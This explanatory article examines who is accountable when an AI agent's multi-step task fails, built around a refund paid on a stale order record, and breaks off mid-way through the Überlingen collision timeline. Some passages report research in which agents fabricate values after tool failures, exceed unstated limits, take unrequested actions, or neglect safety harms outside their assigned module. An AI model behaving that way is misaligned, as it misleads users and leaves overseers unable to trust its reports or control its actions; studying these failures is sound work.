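# Accountability and unclear responsibility in agentic AI: when a failure comes from a step nobody owned

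## AI agents, their steps and the parties around them

Accountability in agentic AI concerns who must answer for the results when software carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it plan, call other programs and act until the task is done. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, write code and make payments. When a run goes wrong, several organisations have usually been involved, and it can be hard to say which one should have caught the mistake.

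### How a run works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a program around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model the task, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are outside software such as a database, a payment service or an email account. The model writes a plan and then a request to use one of the tools. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Each unit of work in this loop, such as reading a record, making a decision or checking a result, is a step. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another request. Apart from its training, the model's only sources of information are its instructions, the user's messages and whatever the tools return.

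How much harm a run can do depends on how the agent is set up. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the set of systems the agent can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself what to do, which depends on how strictly its instructions constrain it and how often a person steps in. It ranges from a person approving every action to the agent finishing the task alone, with a person at most auditing it afterwards.

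Many harnesses store a trace, the record of the steps in one run. A trace is not evidence that the job got done, though it is easily mistaken for it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an AI travel agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

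### A refund that should not have gone out

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that she has posted back a £60 kettle and wants a refund. The agent reads the request and looks up the shop's policy, which allows a refund once the goods have come back. It queries an order tool and receives a record that marks the kettle as "returned". It issues £60 through a payment tool, writes to the customer and closes the case. At the end of the month, an employee reads a sample of closed cases.

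The shop never received the kettle. The customer's parcel may have gone missing in the post, or she may never have sent it. On Monday a warehouse worker scanned another customer's parcel against her order by mistake, then corrected the error on Tuesday morning. But the order tool reads from a copy of the shop's records made overnight, so on Tuesday afternoon it still showed Monday's version, with no date to suggest that it might be out of date.

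The agent's reasoning is hard to fault. The policy required a return, the record showed one, and the amount was right. If the employee picked this case for the sample, he would find the same record in the trace and would probably pass it. The process had no step in which a person or program confirmed with the warehouse that the kettle was there before the refund went out, and nobody inside or outside the shop was responsible for that check.

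Ordinary testing could also miss the gap. Anthropic sketches an automated test for a support agent handling a refund. It checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, processed it, sent a confirmation and resolved the ticket. None of the checks concerns the return of goods. The sketch only illustrates kinds of check, and not every refund involves a return, but a shop that copied the list could have scored the kettle run as a success.

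Sampling closed cases can be sensible in some settings. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent close about 60% of its internal IT tickets with no engineer involved, while a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. Dayos confines this to actions it can fully reverse, such as password resets. IMDA lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions, for which it suggests approval beforehand. The shop samples closed cases as Dayos does, but without limiting the practice to reversible actions.

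### Who can see and change what

The kettle refund involved the following parties, each with a partial view.

| Party | In the refund case | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that makes the language model | Text that reaches its model, so far as its terms allow; nothing of the warehouse | The model's behaviour, for all its customers |
| Deployer | The shop, which put the agent into service | Its policy, its stock and the traces; not the inside of the model | Instructions, tool permissions, and the points where a person must approve |
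| Tool provider | The firms behind the order tool and the payment tool | The queries that reach them, seldom the reason for them | How fresh the data is and what each call allows |
| User | The customer | Her own messages and the replies | What she asks for and what she reports |
| Human reviewer | The employee who samples closed cases | The trace, after the money has gone | Later practice; this refund only by trying to get it back |

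Commercial chains are often longer than this. IMDA puts platform providers and app developers between the model's developer and the deployer. Its illustration also divides responsibilities within the deployer: leaders decide what agents may do, product teams build and monitor them, a security team guards them, and other employees work with what they produce. In the example, the warehouse and the software team that connected the order tool belong to the same company, but this did not prevent the failure.

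Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found control similarly divided. Each agent could make at least three tool calls unaided. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see the environment it runs in. HubSpot has less control over Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents from templates. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to the customer, who cannot inspect the model. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and may see only part of what happens after the customer configures an agent. All the companies had limited control over how their agents interacted with external tools, and the failure in the kettle case occurred in such an interaction. Almost all the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault that one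 developer introduces can affect many deployers who had no part in it.

How much even a deployer can see of its own agent varies by product. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces. Six showed a summary of the model's reasoning without detailed records of the tool calls, and from such a summary the shop might never learn what the order tool had returned. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues worked from what companies had made public by the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so a feature missing from their index may exist without being publicly documented.

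### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the lost £60 can be read in several ways. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role, causal, legal and moral responsibility, and they argue that role and causal responsibility can differ once a machine does part of the work.

Role responsibility consists of the duties attached to a position before anything happens. The reviewer had to read a sample of cases, the order-tool firm had to supply records that it refreshed every night, and the software team had to keep the agent running. No job description or contract in the story included the duty to confirm a return. Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), argues that the responsibilities of public office rest on authority and power and not on physical or mental capacity. If the same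 holds in a shop, the fact that the agent or a clerk could easily have confirmed the return did not give either of them the duty to do so.

Causal responsibility is how far a party's conduct made a difference to the outcome. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution of party *p* = Pr(harm | the run as it happened) − Pr(harm | the same run with *p*'s relevant decisions neutralised)

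If the order tool had used live data instead of the overnight copy, the refund almost certainly would not have been paid, so the contribution of the firm behind the tool is close to 1. The warehouse worker's is also close to 1, because without the bad scan there would have been no false entry to copy. (Contributions need not add up to 1, and a large one need not mean much fault.) The reviewer's is zero, since the money had left before the review began. The process designer's is harder to score, because this manager left out a check and the result depends on what one imagines she did instead.

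Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which can mean paying compensation or a penalty. Here the shop lost its own money, and whether it can recover any from the customer or the order-tool firm will depend on the facts and the contracts. The legal position would be clearer if the customer had returned a faulty kettle and the agent had refused a refund she was owed because the stale record showed nothing received. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), makes a business as responsible for its agent's acts as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The customer would therefore not need to know which step failed. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

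Moral responsibility, the kind that makes blame fair, requires more. Philosophers commonly require that a person had control over what happened and either knew what was happening or could have avoided being ignorant of it. The reviewer had neither control nor knowledge when the payment went out. The warehouse worker made a mistake and corrected it within a day. The manager seems the most likely to be morally responsible if she knew that the order data could be a day old and still let the agent pay out based on it. If nobody had told her, her responsibility depends largely on whether a person in her job should have asked.

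The shop could still easily hold the reviewer responsible, because "refund quality" is in his job description. Douer and Meyer describe how an operator can have a role without the authority to carry it out, and may count as fully responsible in law for an outcome to which he or she contributed very little.

### Accountability as a relation

Unlike these senses, accountability involves giving an explanation. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union governance, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum can question and judge that account, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. Bovens insisted that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. They need not follow every time, and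 they can be as informal as a damaged reputation. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality that people ascribe to an organisation or an official.

In the shop, the forum might be a finance director who notices that the stock count does not match the refunds. She can summon the reviewer, the software team and the firm behind the order tool, and each can give a good account of the work it had agreed to do. The trace will help her, but Bovens holds that openness alone is not accountability, since a record can be open to everyone without anyone having to answer for it. The manager may well have to answer for refunds as a whole, but it was nobody's job to explain the missing confirmation.

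The agent cannot take responsibility for a step nobody owned, however fluently it explains the failure. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's definition of accountability to AI, with developers and users among the actors and regulators among the forums. It also notes that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system.

### The claim that ownership is what fails

Several writers have generalised from cases like this. Kellogg (2025), in *Agents Need Responsibility*, recalls that software teams used to own the automation they built, so when it broke, people called the team lead or product manager and somebody fixed it. Those teams understood the narrow problem they had automated. An agent is a general tool that takes on jobs its builders never foresaw, so it is less clear whom to call. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, analyse companies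 where agents write software faster than people can review it. Changes there can pass every formal approval even though nobody with the authority to approve them also has the time and information to understand them. They argue that this can happen without a technical defect or an individual mistake. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, places the problem between what users authorise and what agents produce, where a series of plausible operations can add up to a result that no one authorised.

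The general claim is that many failures of AI agents arise because no party clearly owned a step, not because the model reasoned badly. A step is clearly owned when an identifiable party has the duty, authority and capacity to see it done properly and has to answer for it.

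## What it means to own a step

The four conditions of ownership (duty, authority, capacity and answerability) have to hold for the same party. In symbols, a step *s* has an owner if there is some party *p* for which

Duty(*p*, *s*) ∧ Authority(*p*, *s*) ∧ Capacity(*p*, *s*) ∧ Answerable(*p*, *s*)

where ∧ means "and". The party can be a person, a team or a company. A shop could meet every condition somewhere and still leave a step without an owner, with the duty in a reviewer's job description, the authority with a manager and the knowledge in the warehouse.

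Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish authority from capacity, and they call it a responsibility vacuum when nobody has both. Authority is the formal right to make a decision take effect, whether or not the person who holds it understands the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong. An expert who has only ten seconds, or who has no access to the underlying records, lacks capacity.

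In the refund case, the step that mattered was confirming the kettle's return before sending the money. Suppose the shop had involved someone in this step but left out one condition. A warehouse clerk with no duty to check might be able to see that the kettle is missing and be entitled to hold the refund, but have no reason to look. A reviewer with no authority might ring the warehouse, learn that the kettle never arrived, and be unable to stop the payment. If he can stop payments but must clear 400 a day from the same stale screen as the agent, he lacks capacity, and he will approve this one because the screen shows "returned". A lack of answerability takes longer to do harm. A clerk with the duty, the authority and the time may confirm every return in September but skip most of them in the December rush. If nobody asks her about it, the shop will go on believing that returns are being checked.

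The owner of a step can have a clerk, a program or the agent do the work. Owners can still do their jobs badly, but then there is someone to ask about what went wrong.

### How ownership breaks down

The simplest defect is that a step has no owner, as in the kettle case. It is hard to spot because everyone completes the work they were given. It can also arise among agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a project-manager agent divide work on a medical program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each coding agent had a module, but none had the job of checking whether the assembled program was safe. With the most capable model tried, the teams tested the whole program less often than a single agent did and were less likely to fix a harm they had found.

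A step can also go unowned when two parties each assume the other is responsible for it. The shop's returns manager may assume that the order-tool firm guarantees current data, while the firm assumes that any shop would check its stock before paying. Either might accept the duty if asked. *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?*, an undated trade column, cites Michael McCullough, president of the consultancy Improving, on a similar stalemate. Business staff know what a good result looks like and technical staff know how to get an agent to produce it, but each side tends to wait for the other.

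Sometimes a step has one owner who lacks the authority or capacity to do the job, like the reviewer with 400 cases a day. The same column suggests that chief information officers are often in this position, answering for agents whose work runs through departments they do not control. Since the organization has already named an owner, it has to give that person the means to do the job or move the duty to someone who has them.

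Finally, a duty can pass at a handoff without the receiver knowing. Suppose that before the agent arrived, a clerk opened the parcels and issued the refunds. She routinely confirmed each return, but nobody wrote that down. A memo then says that the software team "takes over refunds". The manager who wrote it thinks the team now confirms returns, while the team thinks it only has to keep the agent running. The manager's chart shows an owner for the step, but the team doesn't know it has that duty. They would discover the mistake if the team had to state what it was accepting.

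### Ownership failures and other failures

Some bad refunds have causes other than an ownership failure. If the record is marked "not returned" and the agent pays anyway, the agent has made a reasoning error, because it had the information it needed and drew the wrong conclusion. If the policy allows refunds "on return" but doesn't define whether that means posted, scanned or inspected, the specification is vague. If the payment tool sends £60 twice after one correct request, it has a software fault. The order tool in the kettle case had no such fault, because it refreshed its copy every night as its provider had promised.

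These categories overlap, and some researchers let a reviewer record more than one. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) offers nine labels for a failure, including agent, authority, environment and governance, and separates the primary cause from contributing ones. If a travel agent proposes a purchase over its budget, and the system had represented the budget correctly, the failure is the agent's. If the system's description of the task omitted a valid accessibility rule, the fault may lie in that description. A reviewer following the paper could leave an episode contested if two source systems disagree about whether a shipment physically took place, which is close to the kettle case.

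The same symptom can also need different repairs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) attributes the failure to the agent when the agent invents a wrong value to send to a tool. When the tool returns malformed data and the agent doesn't validate it, the paper allows a mixed label, and the repair may belong at the boundary between the agent and the tool.

Ownership can overlap with the other categories because it concerns who should have prevented the failure, while they describe what went wrong inside the step. For example, a vague policy may result from an ownership failure if it was nobody's job to decide what "return" meant.

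### The swap test

To separate ownership from reasoning, it can help to consider which of two changes would have prevented the failure. The first keeps the model but gives the step to a party that meets all four conditions. The second keeps the original ownership but uses the best model available, with the same instructions, tools and information.

| | A better model prevents the failure | A better model does not prevent it |
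|---|---|---|
| A proper owner prevents the failure | The record says "returned" but carries Monday's date, and the agent has a live warehouse tool that it does not use. A more careful model would have used it, and an owner would have required it. | The original case. The record has no date and the agent has no other source, so any model would probably pay. An owner would have arranged a check with the warehouse. |
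| A proper owner does not prevent it | A customer sends back a kettle and a toaster, and asks for a refund on the kettle and a replacement toaster. The agent refunds both. A manager already owns these requests and reads a sensible sample. | The payment tool pays twice after one correct request, although its provider owned the step and had tested it competently. |

This swap test is not an established method, but half of it has a precedent in accident investigation. Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* describes a substitution test devised by Johnston, a human factors specialist and airline training captain. The investigator asks whether someone with comparable qualifications would have acted differently from the person who erred. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the individual only obscures faults in the system. A comparable substitute suited Johnston's purpose,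 which was to judge a person. The swap test needs the best model available, because a comparable model might share the first one's weakness.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways agents fail when they work with other parties' agents, grouped by the part of the interaction that breaks. For each, it suggests where a repair would help most directly. For example, if a lead agent never contacts a listed counterpart that holds material the lead needs, the repair belongs in the model or the harness.

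Because models vary from run to run, one replay proves little, and a real test would compare failure rates. If *f* is the share of runs that fail, then

ownership effect = *f*(old owner, old model) − *f*(new owner, old model)

model effect = *f*(old owner, old model) − *f*(old owner, new model)

Suppose that 40 refunds in 1,000 go wrong, and that a new owner alone would cut this to 4 and a new model alone to 30. The reductions are 36 and 10, which total 46, more than the 40 failures. Provided neither change causes new failures, at least 6 of the 40 belong in the top left cell, where either change alone would have prevented the failure. It would therefore be a mistake to present the two reductions as shares of the blame.

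*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a small calligraphy business's report on a team of AI agents, describes 192 replays of real failures on three tiers of model, each with and without the relevant rule in the instructions. This is close to testing a change of owner, but not the same, because a written rule gives nobody the duty or the means to enforce it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a customer has bought two kettles at different prices and asks for "my kettle refund". The agent guesses that she means the more expensive one. The guess is a reasoning error if the shop had told the agent to ask in such cases and given it a way to do so. If nobody had decided when the agent should ask, the shop also has an ownership problem.

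In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when instructions are incomplete. They ran 48 tasks on every pairing of five models and four harnesses, with full instructions and with parts missing or ambiguous. When they left out the limits on what the agent was permitted to do, agents still finished 77.5% of runs, about as many as with full instructions, but none of the finished runs respected the limits. Agents can hardly be expected to obey limits that nobody stated, so the specification is more at fault here than the agents' reasoning. How often agents asked for clarification varied more with the harness than with the model, mostly because of one harness. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs in that harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. Whoever chooses the harness therefore has some control over whether the agent guesses.

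A failure is harder to classify when a tool returns a wrong value as if it were valid. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, calls these values silent errors. It found that agents often do not suspect the value, may not fetch it again if they do, and may not carry a correction into the final answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that none of 14 models consistently resisted corrupted results, and that an agent could mention the right value and still report the wrong one. That last mistake is plainly one of reasoning, though a better-placed owner might catch it.

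*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) counts it as an agent's error to accept a user's vague description of a device when the agent had a diagnostic tool to check it, but excludes failures that occur because information is unavailable. By this standard, the agent in the original kettle case made no error, while the one that ignored a live warehouse tool did.

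When an agent behaves badly after a tool fails, part of the problem can be that nobody owned the step of handling the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply signalled the failure. None of the nine production prompts in the audit told the agent what to do about a failed tool, and adding one sentence cut dishonest answers about tenfold. The people who wrote those prompts could have added that sentence, so probably nobody thought doing so was their job.

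The opposite case is an agent that notices the gap and fills it. Suppose the refund agent sees that the record has no date, emails the warehouse and waits for a reply. The shop keeps its £60, but the step still has no owner. If the next version of the model stops sending the email, nobody will be checking for the change.

Such initiative is not always welcome. Under the grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an unrequested action is acceptable if the agent asked first or only proposed it, or if the action was reversible and the agent clearly disclosed both the action and a way to undo it. Many unrequested changes, or changes across several systems, count against the agent. Emailing the warehouse would be easy to defend under these rules, but suspending every customer's refunds would not. Srinivasan and colleagues found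 that agents in teams tended to leave alone harms outside their assigned task that they would have dealt with when working alone. They point out that this restraint can be sensible, since uninvited initiative is also dangerous.

### Whether an agent can own a step

An agent can meet three of the four conditions, at least in part. The shop can instruct it to confirm returns, permit it to hold payments and connect it to the warehouse. It may then have more capacity than any reviewer because it can read every record. Srinivasan and colleagues made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole medical program and allowed it to change any file. This was their most reliable remedy when combined with a written safety specification.

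An AI agent is difficult to hold answerable for a step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation, whether to a person or an AI, as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. An agent can report to whoever gave it the work, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners, even though people often treat the owner as the responsible party. An agent also has no money to compensate a customer and no job to lose.

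Others keep ownership with people and give the agent only a limited right to act. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), one record ties an agent to the human who is responsible for it, and a separate credential lets the agent act for a limited time. Alice might authorise her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. After the second date the permission lapses, but Alice is still the accountable owner.

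Owning an agent is also different from owning a step. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "owner" for whoever keeps an agent running and can shut it down, and "mandate" for the authority to act on someone's behalf. A vendor may own the agent while a customer holds the mandate, and the customer answers for what the agent does as long as the mandate lasts. In this sense, a vendor could own the refund agent while the shop owned the step of confirming returns, which the agent would perform for the shop.

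### The objection that any error is a missing check

A sceptic can reply that blaming a failure on an unowned step explains nothing, because in hindsight every error looks like an ownership failure. If the agent misreads a policy, we can say nobody owned the job of checking its reading, and if a checker misses the mistake, we can say nobody owned the job of checking the checker.

Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, comes close to accepting this redescription. Park compares an agent to a well-educated recruit who starts work with no guidance. When the recruit oversteps, it is unclear whether the model reasoned badly or the manager failed to set rules and permissions. Park would settle this by asking whether the system gave the agent enough authority, context and clear criteria for success. Park then attributes wrong results to missing context, supplied knowledge that did not match reality,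 or deficient criteria for judging the work. The remedy is a job description that sets out the agent's mission, workplace, scope, working information and method of evaluation. It has no entry for who answers when the work goes wrong, although a person gives final approval in both of Park's worked examples.

The framework is based on a formula from software engineering, *S*, *K* ⊢ *R*, meaning that a specification *S* and knowledge of the world *K* together guarantee a requirement *R*. In the refund case, *R* is that the shop pays only for goods it has received, and *S* is that the agent pays when the record is marked "returned". *K* is that the record is marked "returned" only when the shop has the goods. *K* was false, which is a better diagnosis than "the AI made a mistake". But the guarantee also depends on the machine doing what *S* requires. An agent that reads "not returned" and pays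 anyway violates *R* even when *S* and *K* are both sound, and Park's three categories don't cover this failure. Park's examples, a business travel assistant and a manager of industrial equipment, are conceptual, and Park asks for partners to test the framework in practice.

In studies of coding agents, the reported cause of failure can depend heavily on the choice of label. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) names "omission and validation failure" as the main problem and attributes only 5.6% of failures directly to a lack of core ability in the model. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) traces most failures of agentic tools to flawed reasoning. The tasks differed, so the results need not conflict, but an agent that skips a requirement and submits its work untested could fit either label.

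In about 91% of the roughly 1,900 failures that the calligraphy business caught, the agent already had the relevant rule and its context. AI workers labelled the failures, and the breakdown is less reliable than the broad finding that missing rules were rare. The firm preferred to address the failures by putting automatic checks at the points where agents use tools. This remedy does not show that the failures happened because nobody owned those checks, since a check can catch errors that its absence did not cause, as a spell-checker does with typing errors.

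An ownership failure can also be redescribed as a reasoning error. In the kettle refund, for example, a wise enough agent would have wondered how old the order record was. Redescriptions in either direction rely on hindsight, and the remedy is to judge by what was available beforehand. An agent reasoned badly only if it could have obtained the information it needed. A missing check is an ownership failure only if a competent person in charge of the process would have foreseen the need for it and could have had it done with effort and expense proportionate to the harm.

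The kettle check would have been reasonable, since the shop could have learned that its data was a day old, and querying the warehouse costs almost nothing. Paying someone to reread every customer's email would have caught the toaster mistake, but few managers would do it to save an occasional £25. If the emails were prescriptions, a second reading would be reasonable, and the same misreading would also count as an ownership failure.

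## How tasks are divided between people and automation

A manager who deploys an agent has to decide which steps people will keep. Psychologists and engineers have studied that decision since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in aircraft, factories and control rooms. They found several ways a division of work that looks sensible can leave a step that nobody can answer for.

### What people and machines do better

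The best-known early work on dividing tasks between people and machines came from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) advised a US government board on research into which tasks each should do. Its comparison of people and machines became known as Fitts's list.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
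|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

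The ten psychologists who wrote the list warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do, and they called some of their statements little better than informed opinion.

Designers came to use the list to assign each task to people or machines, whichever did it better. But Fitts and colleagues also advised dividing primary responsibility clearly among the people in a system, which bears more directly on ownership. They thought the best-informed person should make each decision, close to where the information arises, and that no one should have too much to do. For example, a pilot knows how much fuel is left and whether ice is forming, while a controller on the ground knows the traffic over a wide area. By the same reasoning, the shop should let the warehouse decide whether a kettle has come back.

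Fitts and colleagues also doubted that people could watch over automatic machinery. Someone with little to do gets bored and stops paying attention, but they need to have been following events to take over in an emergency. Fitts and colleagues treated these doubts as a hypothesis that still needed testing. They proposed that machines monitor people instead. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A shop could similarly use a payment tool that blocks a refund until the warehouse confirms the goods.

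### Levels and functions

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank, who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between person and machine with a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. The refund agent is at about level 8, since it pays without asking and leaves a trace that people can check.

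*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. A single level of automation for the whole job can't show which part is automated.

| Function | In the refund process | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Scan the parcel, copy the records overnight, look up the order | A warehouse worker scans; software does the rest |
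| Analyse information | Compare the record with the refund policy | The agent |
| Decide | Choose to pay | The agent |
| Act | Send £60 and write to the customer | The agent, through its tools |

The kettle failure began in the function in the first row, so asking a clerk to approve each decision would probably not have prevented it. A live query to the warehouse would have prevented it, and the shop could then have left the other three functions fully automatic.

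Experiments support treating the functions separately, although the results are not simple. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. They benefited most when the automation carried out actions, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Adding a person to a step therefore does not necessarily improve it.

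Researchers dispute how far such findings apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move towards the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Shneiderman (2020) objects to the assumption behind a single scale that more automation must mean less human control, and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. In the shop, this could mean an agent that handles every ordinary refund under conditions that the returns manager sets and can change, with a button to halt all payments.

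### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work left to the operator of an automated plant. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, but operators still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This can leave operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support. Most often, they have to watch the system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone.

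Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms detect problems better than people do, but someone then has to notice when an alarm stops working.

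Taking over is difficult because skills fade with disuse and because an operator needs a sense of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but a person who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Early automated plants also benefited from the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. The same could happen at the shop. If its first reviewer is the clerk who used to open the parcels, she may remember that the order screen lags behind the warehouse, but her replacement would have no reason to suspect it.

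A more serious problem arises when a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. It gives the monitor a duty they cannot carry out. She agreed with several other writers that dividing tasks by Fitts's list was no longer enough, because the list did not cover how people and computers work together or how people keep their skills.

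One of her recommendations, that automatic systems should fail obviously, would have helped with the kettle. She reasoned that a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. The order tool displayed a day-old record exactly like a fresh one.

These problems have lasted, as the title of the 2017 review *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* indicates. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because they cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an undated practitioner's essay, applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which agents act and a person monitors them.

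### Answering for a result without controlling it

Operators are in what Douer and Meyer call a responsibility-authority double bind when they must answer for a result they have no power to change. The reviewer who could ring the warehouse but could not stop a payment was in this position. Giving the operator authority does not always solve the problem. Douer and Meyer point out that the system may be too opaque for the operator to use that authority well, or that chance may decide most outcomes.

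A person can have the authority to intervene and still be right not to use it, as a case from an Israeli cheese factory shows. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an operator there who looks after 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full container as empty, and flushing ruins the milk. The operator can climb up and look inside first, but this takes 15 minutes and delays production.

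An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that their own sense of whether a container was empty was right about 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects a false alarm, the container is therefore almost certainly empty, and the expected losses in shekels are:

go and look: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748

flush at once: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11

The best policy is always to obey the alert. An operator who follows this policy has no causal responsibility for the outcome, as measured by the researchers' ResQu model.

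The researchers asked five employees to judge a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier and was away on another job. Of the five, the control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct and the operator's responsibility was low. The supervisor held the operator fully responsible for not calling to ask, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar answers. Five people at one factory are too few to show how common such judgments are. A full container lasts about four hours on average, so one filled half an hour ago is unlikely to be empty. A program that compared each alert with the time of the last filling could probably have caught the error, with far less effort than sending the operator up a ladder after every alert.

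### Several controllers on one process

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that can find such gaps before an accident. It is meant to cover accidents in which every component works as designed. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them, then draws the controllers, which are the people, programs and organisations that give commands to a process and receive information about its state.

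For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how a controller could make each of these errors. Often the controller has wrong information about the process. In the refund case, "pay" is a dangerous command when the goods are missing, and the agent's warehouse data can be a day old. An analyst who traced that data back to its source would find the delay.

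When several controllers act on the same process, the analyst also compares their commands. The commands leave a gap if the warehouse and the office each expect the other to hold back doubtful refunds. They overlap if the agent and a clerk can both refund the same order, because the customer may then get two refunds. They conflict if the fraud team freezes an account while the agent is paying money into it. The remedy depends on what each controller knows about the others' commands and on which command prevails.

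### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The two aircraft had been flying at the same height on crossing paths, and air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. Each also carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, orders one crew to climb and the other to descend. The sequence of events below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

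| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew, who are already starting down, to climb. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
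| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, then reports the other aircraft on the wrong side. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent. The controller does not notice the message, which overlaps with other radio traffic. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot points this out too. |
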